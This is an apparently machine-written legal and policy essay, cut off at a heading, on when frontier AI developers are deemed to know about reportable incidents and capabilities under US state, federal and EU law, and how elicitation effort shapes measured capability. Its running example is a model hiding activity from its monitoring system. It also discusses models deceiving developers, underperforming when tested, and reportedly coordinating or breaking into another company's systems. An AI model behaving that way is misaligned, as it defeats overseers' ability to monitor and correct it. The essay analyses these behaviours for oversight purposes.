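# When an AI developer counts as knowing what its model can do: reporting and pre-release duties

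## The duties, and where knowledge enters them

Frontier developers, as American lawmakers call the companies that train general-purpose AI models with the most computing power, have legal duties to report certain incidents and assess their models' risks. Laws imposing these duties are already in force in California and the European Union, and take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. Reporting deadlines, set in hours or days, mostly run from when the company discovers an incident, becomes aware of one, or learns enough to believe that one has happened. That moment can be hard to identify, because staff may record what a model did months before anyone understands what it meant.

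Californian law gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. Suppose that on 10 March a developer tries out a new model on routine office work, and an engineer notices a gap in the monitoring log but attributes it to a software fault. On 9 June a colleague rereads the log and works out that the model had been hiding part of its activity from the monitoring system. The report was due on 25 March if discovery means seeing the gap, but is due on 24 June if it means understanding the gap. The company may also argue in June that it still can't tell whether the behaviour is dangerous enough to count, in which case the 15 days have not begun.

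### Knowing what?

"The company knew" can refer to three different facts. A company can know that an event happened, such as the gap in the log. It can know that a model has a capability, meaning something the model can do when people prompt it, equip it or train it further with a stated amount of effort. And it can know that the capability creates a serious risk, which also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how much harm could follow. On 10 March the engineer knew only of an event. By 9 June the colleague knew of a capability, because the model had shown that it could hide activity from that monitor, but nobody had yet formed a view of the risk.

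A developer may also establish in a planned test that a model can do something alarming, and judge the risk to be grave, before there is any event outside the test to report.

### Two kinds of duty

An incident duty obliges a developer to report an event to an authority within a set time. That time starts when the developer knows of the event, so later disputes will be about when it knew. A pre-deployment duty obliges a developer to test, disclose, safeguard or hold back a model before releasing or using it. The deadline for this duty depends on the company's own plans, and its knowledge informs what it discloses or decides.

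A developer that knows very little can therefore meet a pre-deployment deadline with a document that contains very little. Whether it has broken the law depends on whether the law also requires it to investigate what its model can do. In the EU, Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may stem from them. California's approach is less direct. Large developers must write, publish and comply with their own safety policy, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework, but each developer decides how demanding the tests in it are.

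### Degrees of knowing

Lawyers distinguish several grades of knowledge and belief, four of which matter here. Actual knowledge is awareness of a fact. Wilful blindness is deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one believes is probably true. Reasonable belief exists when the facts someone has learned would lead a sensible person to believe something, even without certainty. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a party as knowing because they would have known it if they had taken reasonable care.

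Reasonable belief is judged on the facts the developer already has, while constructive knowledge also counts the facts it would have had if it had looked properly. In the example, the developer had no actual knowledge of any concealment on 10 March. It is arguable whether a gap in a log was enough for a reasonable belief. If any competent team would have reread the log that week, the developer had constructive knowledge in March. If the engineer suspected concealment and left the log unread to avoid finding out, that was wilful blindness.

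### The trigger words

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes Illinois as the third state to use the same core template, after California and New York. The three states' definitions are almost identical, but their laws use different wording to set when a deadline starts.

California came first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and directs incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Its long list of definitions does not include "discovering". In May 2026, the legal database Counsel Stack showed the reporting clause in its original wording. The scheme is also not fully settled in practice. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still treated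 California in November as a state that was making its first implementation choices and would need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reached the government.

New York passed its own statute in December 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Legislature's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or when it learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. The clause doesn't specify which starting point applies when both happen. Counting from the earlier one is surely the better reading, since a developer could otherwise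 postpone its determination for as long as it liked and the words about reasonable belief would have no effect.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, drops the determination and keeps only the reasonable belief. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reported. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most operational requirements apply by 2028. The duties to publish a framework and to hire an independent auditor start in 2028. The incident clause has no later start date, so it should bind developers from 1 January 2027.

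The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same 72-hour wording in its text dated 22 July. In mid-September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, an explainer on CNA found no federal law aimed specifically at frontier developers and no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour on discovery. Davis Wright Tremaine regard the New York and California statutes as prime targets for a presidential order that directs federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws.

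The European Union has two incident-reporting duties that are easy to confuse. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) explained that Article 73 of the AI Act concerns high-risk AI systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as hiring, while Article 55(1)(c) concerns general-purpose models with systemic risk. Frontier developers mainly face Article 55(1)(c), which requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and does not mention awareness or belief. A recital (an explanatory passage) of the Act ties the duty to the moment when a model causes a serious incident despite efforts to prevent one.

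The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models supplies the missing deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Code as voluntary, though the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that sign Commitment 9 promise an initial report within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer may hear of a cyberattack weeks before it learns that the attackers used its model. But it cannot wait for proof of cause, because the same deadlines apply where it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood".

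For high-risk systems, *Article 73* of the EU AI Act combines the two ideas. The provider must report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link between it and the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act less than a month before then, so that date needs to be checked against the amendment.

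| Text | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Status, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, California Legislature | "discovering the critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours on discovering an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York State Legislature | "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Signed; effective 1 January 2027 |
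| SB 315, Illinois General Assembly | "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Signed; effective 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, U.S. House of Representatives | "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Bill, introduced July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 52(1) | "that requirement is met or it becomes known that it will be met" | Two weeks | Applies since August 2025 |
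| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), Mishcon de Reya | No knowledge word | "without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 73, EU AI Act | "becomes aware of the serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure | Original start date August 2026; Act since amended |

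None of these clauses contains the phrase "should have known", so a court or regulator would have to read constructive knowledge into them for it to apply.

The choice of words could greatly affect the size of a penalty. New York and Illinois cap penalties for large developers at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so the penalty for one late report is limited however late it is. The federal bill also has a cap of $1 million, but it treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. In the March example, assuming the episode qualifies as an incident, a developer that files on 12 June is on time if its reasonable belief arose on 9 June. If a court finds that it arose on 10 March, the report is 91 days late and the maximum penalty under the federal bill is around $91 million.

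The drawbacks of reporting early are smaller because all three states let a developer amend its report when it learns more, and Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Whatever "discovering" means, a developer has to discover a critical safety incident, and that is a narrow class. California, New York and Illinois define it in the same four parts:

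1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), changes them or takes them, without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

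"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

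Three of the four parts require actual harm, and when people die or a billion dollars' worth of property is lost, somebody outside the company will usually notice. The fourth, deception, can happen entirely inside a developer's offices and hurt no one, and the developer may be the only party that ever learns of it. The knowledge standard therefore matters most for deception, which is also where the law requires the most knowledge. The developer has to know of an event (the model deceived it), understand something about a capability (the deception worked against its controls or was aimed at them) and judge a risk (the episode demonstrates a material increase). On 9 June the company in the example knows about the event and the capability, but reasonable people inside it could disagree about the risk for weeks.

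The exclusion for evaluations narrows the clause further. The evaluation group METR notes in a guide to these rules that deceptive behaviour in a test designed to elicit deception does not count as an incident. This is reasonable, because a developer that had to file a report whenever its tests elicited deception would have a reason to run fewer of them. But it means that behaviour which is potentially reportable when it appears by accident is exempt when testers set out to elicit it. The March episode falls within the clause only because the developer was trying the model out on office work.

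The U.S. House of Representatives bill would remove the injury requirement from theft of model weights and from loss of control, so that either would count as an incident as soon as it happened. This would considerably increase the number of incidents that only the developer can see. Neither the bill nor the state laws define loss of control, so the developer has to decide what it is supposed to notice.

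### A dangerous capability with no incident

Suppose a planned test shows that an unreleased model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The developer has actual knowledge of the capability and thinks the risk is serious. No one has stolen the model or used it for harm, and it has not deceived anyone. Under the three state laws, there is no critical safety incident, so neither the 15-day nor the 72-hour period starts.

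The California Legislature found that timely incident reporting lets the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public, and New York adopted a very similar finding. Yet the reporting duty in both states covers incidents but not the emergence of a capability. CNA described the same gap at federal level, where a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly unless another law applies, for example because of a data breach or an effect on investors.

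Knowledge of a capability still matters under the state laws, but less directly. One way is through the definition of an incident, because judging whether an act of deception demonstrates increased catastrophic risk requires some view of what the model can do.

A large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, so it should reveal the weapons finding, but only on release. Letting outside evaluators try the model does not count as release, and a model that stays in-house never needs a transparency report. Developers may also redact what they publish for public safety or national security, and could plausibly cite either to say little about a biological weapons test. Smaller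 frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator must agree to it. A developer that learns of a capability the day after sending a summary could wait three months before telling anyone. The duty also covers only assessments the developer has actually made. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, and the developer breaks the law if it ignores that framework. But a developer that follows a lax framework has little to summarise.

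The remaining route is SB 53's ban on misleading statements. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban does not apply to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable ...". Both conditions must hold, so a developer that sincerely believed its model was harmless, after tests no competent team would have relied on, meets the first but may well fail the second. The reasonableness condition is the closest the state laws come to constructive knowledge, because a court can hardly decide whether a statement was reasonable without asking what the developer ought to have checked first. The ban covers only statements, so a developer that says nothing about the weapons finding when no report is due does not violate it.

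The federal bill has a similar ban, but only on "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in the developer's transparency report. It includes the same exception for good faith and reasonableness. It is hard to see what the exception would do there, because a developer rarely acts in good faith when it makes a statement it knows is inaccurate. The word "knowingly" would also exempt the sincere but careless developer, whom California's wording can cover.

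Employees are more likely than the public to hear of such a finding. SB 53 protects certain employees who report information to the state attorney general or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. So an employee may be protected for reporting the weapons capability even when the company has no duty to report it.

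European law contains a duty triggered by capability itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after "it becomes known" that the model will meet it. The condition is that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced general-purpose models. In practice, the amount of training computation largely determines which models qualify. The provider reports that its model is very capable in general, and need not mention biological weapons. When the model meets the condition, the two-week period starts whether or not the provider knows, so a provider whose model reaches that level without anyone noticing is still late after two weeks.

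## What it means for a model to have a capability

Article 52 treats a capability as a fact about the model, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Some facts about a model are easy to establish, such as the number of parameters, which anyone with the files can count. A capability is harder to establish because it is a disposition, a property that shows only under certain conditions, as a glass's fragility shows only when it is struck or dropped. How much of a capability shows depends on how much effort someone puts into drawing it out.

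### Capability at a budget

Testers call the work of drawing out a model's capabilities elicitation. They may write better prompts, connect the model to tools such as a web browser, let it work for longer, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrow task. Each method requires money, computing power or staff time.

Let s(m, e) be the average score that model m gets on a test when the tester uses method e. The model's capability at budget b is then

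c(m, b) = the highest s(m, e) among all methods e that cost at most b.

The developer's measured score is the highest s(m, e) among the methods it actually tried. The elicitation gap is c(m, b) minus the measured score, and it can be negative only if the developer tried a method that cost more than b. The scores have to be averages over repeated runs, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), a study of the best performance that 21 models could achieve at each level of cost, had to correct for this bias.

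Suppose a model solves 30% of the tasks in a test with a plain prompt, which costs $100. It solves 55% with tools, which cost $2,000, and 80% after fine-tuning, which costs $50,000. No other method does better at these prices. A developer that tried only the plain prompt and the tools reports 55%, so its elicitation gap is zero at a budget of $2,000 and 25 points at $50,000. If the developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards at 60%, the reported score would not trigger them, but the fine-tuned score would.

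All three figures measure the model's capability, but at different budgets, so "the capability" has no single value until someone specifies a budget. The obvious choice is the budget of the people who might misuse the model. A hobbyist with a chat window gets 30%, while a criminal group that has stolen the weights could afford to reach 80%. At least one company's safety framework takes this approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it as tying elicitation effort to the resources of the expected attackers, but marks it down for not specifying those resources. How much testing the law requires of a developer is a separate question.

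The budget also keeps the definition from becoming empty. With unlimited money, someone could train almost any model to do almost anything, and the result would reveal little about the original model. Some people would object to counting fine-tuning at all. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model by its architecture and parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so on a strict reading the 80% belongs to a different model. That distinction is philosophically neat but would make a poor legal rule, because anyone who holds the weights can turn one model into the other for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

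### Trying, luck and noise

Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They illustrate this with a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he hasn't lost the ability. Another man, who has memorised the labels of the vases on the table, gets every answer right but may not have the ability. Similarly, a model can fail a test of a capability it has, and it can pass without having the capability if it has already seen the answers.

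So a score can be too high as well as too low. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives a further reason why scores can be too high: a task precise enough to put in a benchmark (a standard test) is also precise enough for developers to train on. A model may also perform below its ability when it suspects it is being tested, as Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

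*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a rival definition, which treats a capability as a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts its success across tasks, much as psychologists treat mathematical ability in people. Under this definition, two models that both score 55% can differ in ability if they fail on different questions. It is the better definition for predicting how a model will do on new tasks. But c(m, b) is better suited to a safety threshold because it directly shows whether someone could get the model to cross it.

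Whichever definition a developer prefers, Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, object that the usual practice of averaging a model's scores treats errors as random noise. They model a score as the true ability plus shifts caused by the wording of the question, the software settings and the surrounding context, plus noise. Repeating the test averages out the noise but not the shifts, so a developer that runs a poor prompt a thousand times gets a very precise but inaccurate estimate of the model's ability.

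### Why testing gives a floor

Nobody can measure c(m, b) exactly, because that would require trying every method. A score shows that the capability is at least that high. Someone can prove that an elicitation gap exists by getting a higher score than the developer did, but no one can prove that the gap is zero.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this formally in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place the danger of an AI system on a single scale and estimate it as the highest level that any test detected. They assume that tests never raise false alarms, so the estimate can't exceed the truth. If a system is a distance d past a threshold and tests detect danger at a constant rate r per unit of the scale, the chance of missing that the system has passed the threshold is e^(−rd). With r = 2, that chance is 37% for a system half a unit past the threshold and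 14% for one a full unit past it. If the developer has no tests for the range between the threshold and the system's true level, r is zero there and a miss is certain. In practice nobody knows r with any accuracy, but the model is still useful for showing that imperfect testing makes systems look safer than they are.

### How large the gap is

The early evidence came from techniques applied to models after training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement as each technique gave. For most of the techniques surveyed, the estimate was more than five times as much, and for some more than 20 times. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper reports no experiments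 of its own, and the researchers it cites may have chosen benchmarks that favored their techniques. But its practical suggestion is still a good one: developers should leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model's tested ability reaches the dangerous level.

Computer security has since provided stark examples. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, note that a Meta test suite originally recorded success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of task. Google's Project Zero, a security research team, raised these to 100% and 76% by making simple changes to the software around the model. On another test, the best of the first published results was 40%, and a later team reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks' work.

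Petrov and Volkov also held a competition with a prize pool of $7,500. They chose 20 challenges, expecting AI to solve about half, based on how their own agent (a model set up to act on its own through tools) had done on similar ones. Four of the seven agents that entered each solved 19. Petrov and Volkov's own agent solved 14, so they had misjudged the difficulty as well as the value of better elicitation. The entrants may also have used different models.

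The clearest example from a developer's own safety testing concerns Anthropic. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the company tested two versions of its Claude Sonnet model on part of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24. METR had earlier elicited a score of 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. That gap between METR's result and Anthropic's was ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the two models. The post says its examples are cherry-picked, so this one shows that a large gap can occur at a leading developer but not how often it does.

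We can expect gaps partly because developers have tended to leave out the strongest methods. A former OpenAI researcher argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions fine-tuned for a dangerous task, and that there was limited evidence it had done so. In the earlier example, this amounts to reporting the 55% without looking for the 80%. A commenter on the post pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist on release day, because outsiders keep inventing better software to run it with. That is fair, so what a developer could have found at release may be less than c(m, b), which covers methods nobody has thought of yet.

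The closest thing to a direct measurement of c(m, b) is a Princeton study, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) fixed the model and the budget, at eight hours of one high-end chip's time, and looked for the method that helped most. Even on this very small budget, the best result beat the starting score by more than 40% in relative terms. The figure doesn't carry over to frontier models, because the model was a fairly small open one and the final test had only 36 tasks, drawn from a competition for high school students.

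The best evidence for frontier models concerns running time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, worked with the security firm Irregular to test how agents performed when they could work for much longer than usual. They measured the work in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that for about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. At the 50 million limit, the average run cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. A full evaluation needs many runs, but at those prices a frontier developer could hardly say that it can't afford longer tests.

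But the gain is not universal. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limits for six frontier models on five benchmarks outside computer security.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
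| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the top two rows varied a lot from model to model, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. In half of the runs, the testers told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A real user with no answer key could not give the model this feedback. In computer security, though, the feedback is realistic because an attack visibly works or fails.

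The models in the bottom rows may not have reached their limits. McFadyen and colleagues tested one general approach, and another may do better. On SWE-bench Verified, a related software test, the research group Epoch AI changed only the scaffold, the software that steers the model and gives it tools. This shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

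The gap also seems to be growing. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared models by the length of security task they complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. For the best models, this was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones. A developer that keeps using the same test settings will therefore tend to underestimate each new model by more than the last.

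### Capabilities that appear only in combination

A tester who runs one copy of a model, briefly and without tools, can miss some capabilities altogether. One reason is that tools and retries can make an unreliable model dependable at a job without making it better at any single step. Suppose a job has five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the job 59% of the time. If a tool shows whether each step worked, and the model can try each step twice, it completes the job 95% of the time (assuming the attempts are independent).

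Making more attempts has a similar effect. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of 20 looks weak in a test that allows one attempt, but if 90 independent copies try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. Davidson and colleagues give the example of AlphaCode, a programming system. A small version with a million attempts at each problem beat a version trained with about 100 times as much computing power but limited to a thousand attempts. Repeated attempts help only if someone or something can recognise the successful one. They also help less when a failed attempt changes the situation, as when a failed login locks an account. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across several short attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model's earlier actions had lasting effects.

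Other tasks require one long attempt. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded every model as failing, including any that could finish with a higher limit.

Copies of a model can also divide the work, with one copy assigning tasks to the others and collecting the results, and different models can make up for each other's weaknesses. *The Capability Frontier* found that models get different questions right, so a user who always picked the best model for each question would do better than any single model. No real user chooses that well, so the paper's results are an upper limit on what combining models this way can achieve.

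Under the definition above, running 90 copies is a method that costs about 90 times as much, and c(m, b) includes it whenever the budget allows. Excluding it would let a developer disown what its model does for any customer who runs several copies at once. A developer might still argue that the ability belongs to the whole arrangement and not to the model, since the statutes refer to a "frontier model". Harding and Sharadin lend this argument some support, because they would treat very complex scaffolding as creating a new model.

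Testing every combination is impossible, so testers look for shortcuts. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes testing for the component skills that a dangerous action requires, and telling governments as soon as a developer finds one. This should give earlier warning than waiting for the complete ability. It is less useful for ruling out a danger, because a tool or another model may supply a missing skill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice among the large developers, similarly says that new kinds of input and output may justify thorough testing if they could help with laboratory work in biology, even when the model's general scores are unremarkable.

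### From the fact to understanding it

A developer's understanding of a capability depends on four things:

1. The model can do it.
2. A record shows it.
3. Someone has read the record.
4. Someone has grasped what it meant.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. The elicitation gap explains how a model can have an ability that no record shows. If a developer stops its tests at 10 million tokens, it has no record of the tasks its model would have solved at 40 million. Records also come from outside planned tests, such as from training logs or staff using the model at work, so an ability the tests missed may still be recorded.

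Evidence of a capability in a transcript may go unread, partly because a thorough evaluation involves hundreds of long runs and people will mostly look at the final scores. The transcript of a failed run may show the model completing the hardest part of the task before running out of tokens, but a score of zero gives nobody a reason to open it.

Reading the evidence is also not enough to know what a model can do. The engineer in the March example read the monitoring log and misunderstood it. The same mistake is harder to notice with test scores. Someone at Anthropic presumably read Sonnet 3.7's score of 0.24, but METR's earlier result suggests that the score was a lower bound on the model's capability. A reader who took it for the model's limit would have misunderstood what the model could do.

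Such misreadings are easier to make when the record leaves out how the testers got the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a test set-up. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that all the developers' reports it examined were weak at listing elicitation conditions in detail. AISI reported these conditions properly in May 2026. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's set-up and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resembled those in its test. It also warned that results under this token limit understated what the best models could do.

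A developer may not understand what its models can do even after a dramatic incident. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a timeline in which an outage led OpenAI to discover that models in training were coordinating with one another. According to the timeline, OpenAI fixed the immediate faults and resumed training, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Staff who had seen the models coordinate may not have realized the models could do it again, or may have realized it and thought the fixes would hold.

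## How sure a developer must be: actual knowledge and reasonable belief

Staff can read a record carefully and still be unsure what it means. In the March example, a colleague works out on 9 June that the model has been hiding part of its activity from the monitoring system. This counts as a critical safety incident only if it demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk. Suppose the company thinks the answer depends on whether the model could carry out a major cyberattack without human help. Its security team estimates a 20% chance that the model could, and runs a test to find out.

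The test detects the capability in 70% of models that have it and gives a false alarm in 5% of models that don't. Among 1,000 models like this one, about 200 have the capability, and the test detects it in 140 of them. It also gives a false alarm for 40 of the other 800. So 180 models test positive, and 140 of those (78%) have the capability. Of the 820 that test negative, 60 (about 7%) have it.

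On 15 June the result comes back positive. There is now a 78% chance that the company has an incident to report. Whether it must report depends on how sure the law requires it to be.

### Actual knowledge

The US Supreme Court considered what counts as actual knowledge in a pensions case, *Intel v. Sulyma*. Christopher Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued the managers of the company's retirement plans in 2015 for investing imprudently in hedge funds and private equity. The law gave him six years to sue, but only three from the date he had "actual knowledge" of the breach. Intel had sent him documents describing the investments or posted them on a website. According to SCOTUSblog's *Justices unanimously side with retirement-plan participant in plain reading of “actual knowledge”*, he had opened some of them but testified that, three years before he sued, he had not known where his money was.

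The Court unanimously took Sulyma's side in February 2020, holding that to have actual knowledge of something, a person must "in fact be aware of it". Intel had argued that someone who receives a document has actual knowledge of what it says. The justices replied that this describes what the person could learn with reasonable effort, which is constructive knowledge. Willamette Law Online's *Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020) summarises the holding as making constructive knowledge insufficient. The justices also pointed out that the Secretary of Labor, who can bring the same kind of lawsuit, receives reports from pension plans every year and, on Intel's reading, would have actual knowledge of everything in them.

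A frontier developer is in a similar position with its test transcripts, but it deserves less sympathy because it produces them and decides how many people read them. If a positive result arrives on 15 June and nobody opens the file until 30 June, the company has no actual knowledge of the result for those 15 days.

A company still can't simply deny having known. The justices left open the usual ways of proving knowledge, including circumstantial evidence and wilful blindness, and SCOTUSblog notes that electronic records of what someone opened could matter in later cases. If a developer's systems log who opened the file and when, an engineer who opened it on 15 June will find it hard to deny knowing the result.

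But the company can know the result without knowing that the model has the capability. More than one in five positive results are false alarms, and if this is one of them, there is no capability to know about. A strict court might therefore find that the company had actual knowledge only after further evidence confirmed the capability. After a second positive result from an independent test, the chance that the model has the capability would rise to 98%, and it would be hard to believe a company that still said it didn't know.

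### What "discovering" means in California

SB 53's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. That word has a special meaning in limitation statutes, the laws that set deadlines for suing, and the US Supreme Court explained it in *Merck & Co. v. Reynolds* (2010).

In November 2003, investors sued the drug company Merck for knowingly misrepresenting the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. They had two years to sue from "the discovery of the facts constituting the violation". In March 2000, Merck had announced a study in which about four in 1,000 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with one in 1,000 on another painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that the difference might arise because naproxen protects the heart. When the investors sued, the study's results had been public for more than three years, but their meaning was in dispute and the investors had little evidence that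 Merck disbelieved its own explanation.

The majority held that the two years begin when the investors discover the facts or when reasonably diligent investors would have discovered them, whichever comes first. The period can start even if the investors never investigated, but a reason to investigate is not enough to start it. The investors sued in time because nothing that had happened more than two years earlier showed that Merck intended to deceive.

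On this reading, the gap in the log on 10 March was at most a reason to investigate. If competent staff would have needed four days to work out what it meant, and could also have tested the model by then, the developer "discovered" the incident on 14 March. Its report was therefore due on 29 March, more than two months before anyone at the company understood what had happened.

There is a decent argument for reading SB 53 in the same way. Courts have long interpreted "discovery" like this in limitation statutes, and the majority's examples include a California appeal decision from 1913. Legislators who use the word may intend that established meaning. The reading also fits the purpose of reporting, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill describes as making sure that severe events "are tracked and addressed in a timely manner". The committee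 also paraphrased the deadline as 15 days from the incident, but this deserves little weight because it would make a developer late in reporting an incident that nobody could have detected.

The argument for actual discovery starts with the word's ordinary meaning. Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result in *Merck* but not with this part of the reasoning, quoted a dictionary that defines discovery as finding out something "previously unknown or unrecognized". The majority accepted that one could read the word that way but relied on its special meaning in limitation statutes. Courts developed the discovery rule to give extra time to people whom fraud had kept in ignorance, and it is fair to expect diligence in return. SB 53, which is not a limitation statute, imposes a duty on developers and penalises them for missing the deadline.

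The rest of the section supports the same reading. In the text Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer that "discovers" an imminent risk of death or serious injury must disclose the incident within 24 hours, and a developer that "discovers information" after filing may amend its report. A developer cannot amend a report with information it merely should have found. Scalia argued that a word should normally keep one meaning within the same legal context, which here would be actual discovery.

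Actual discovery is probably the better reading of SB 53, though a court could disagree, especially if the developer had ignored obvious signs. Knowing the facts that make an episode a "critical safety incident" should be enough, even if the company's lawyers haven't decided that it qualifies. Otherwise, they could postpone the deadline indefinitely by not deciding. In the example, the necessary facts include the capability, so a strict court would count the deadline from when the capability was confirmed. If a second test comes back positive on 22 June, the report is due on 7 July.

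### Reasonable belief

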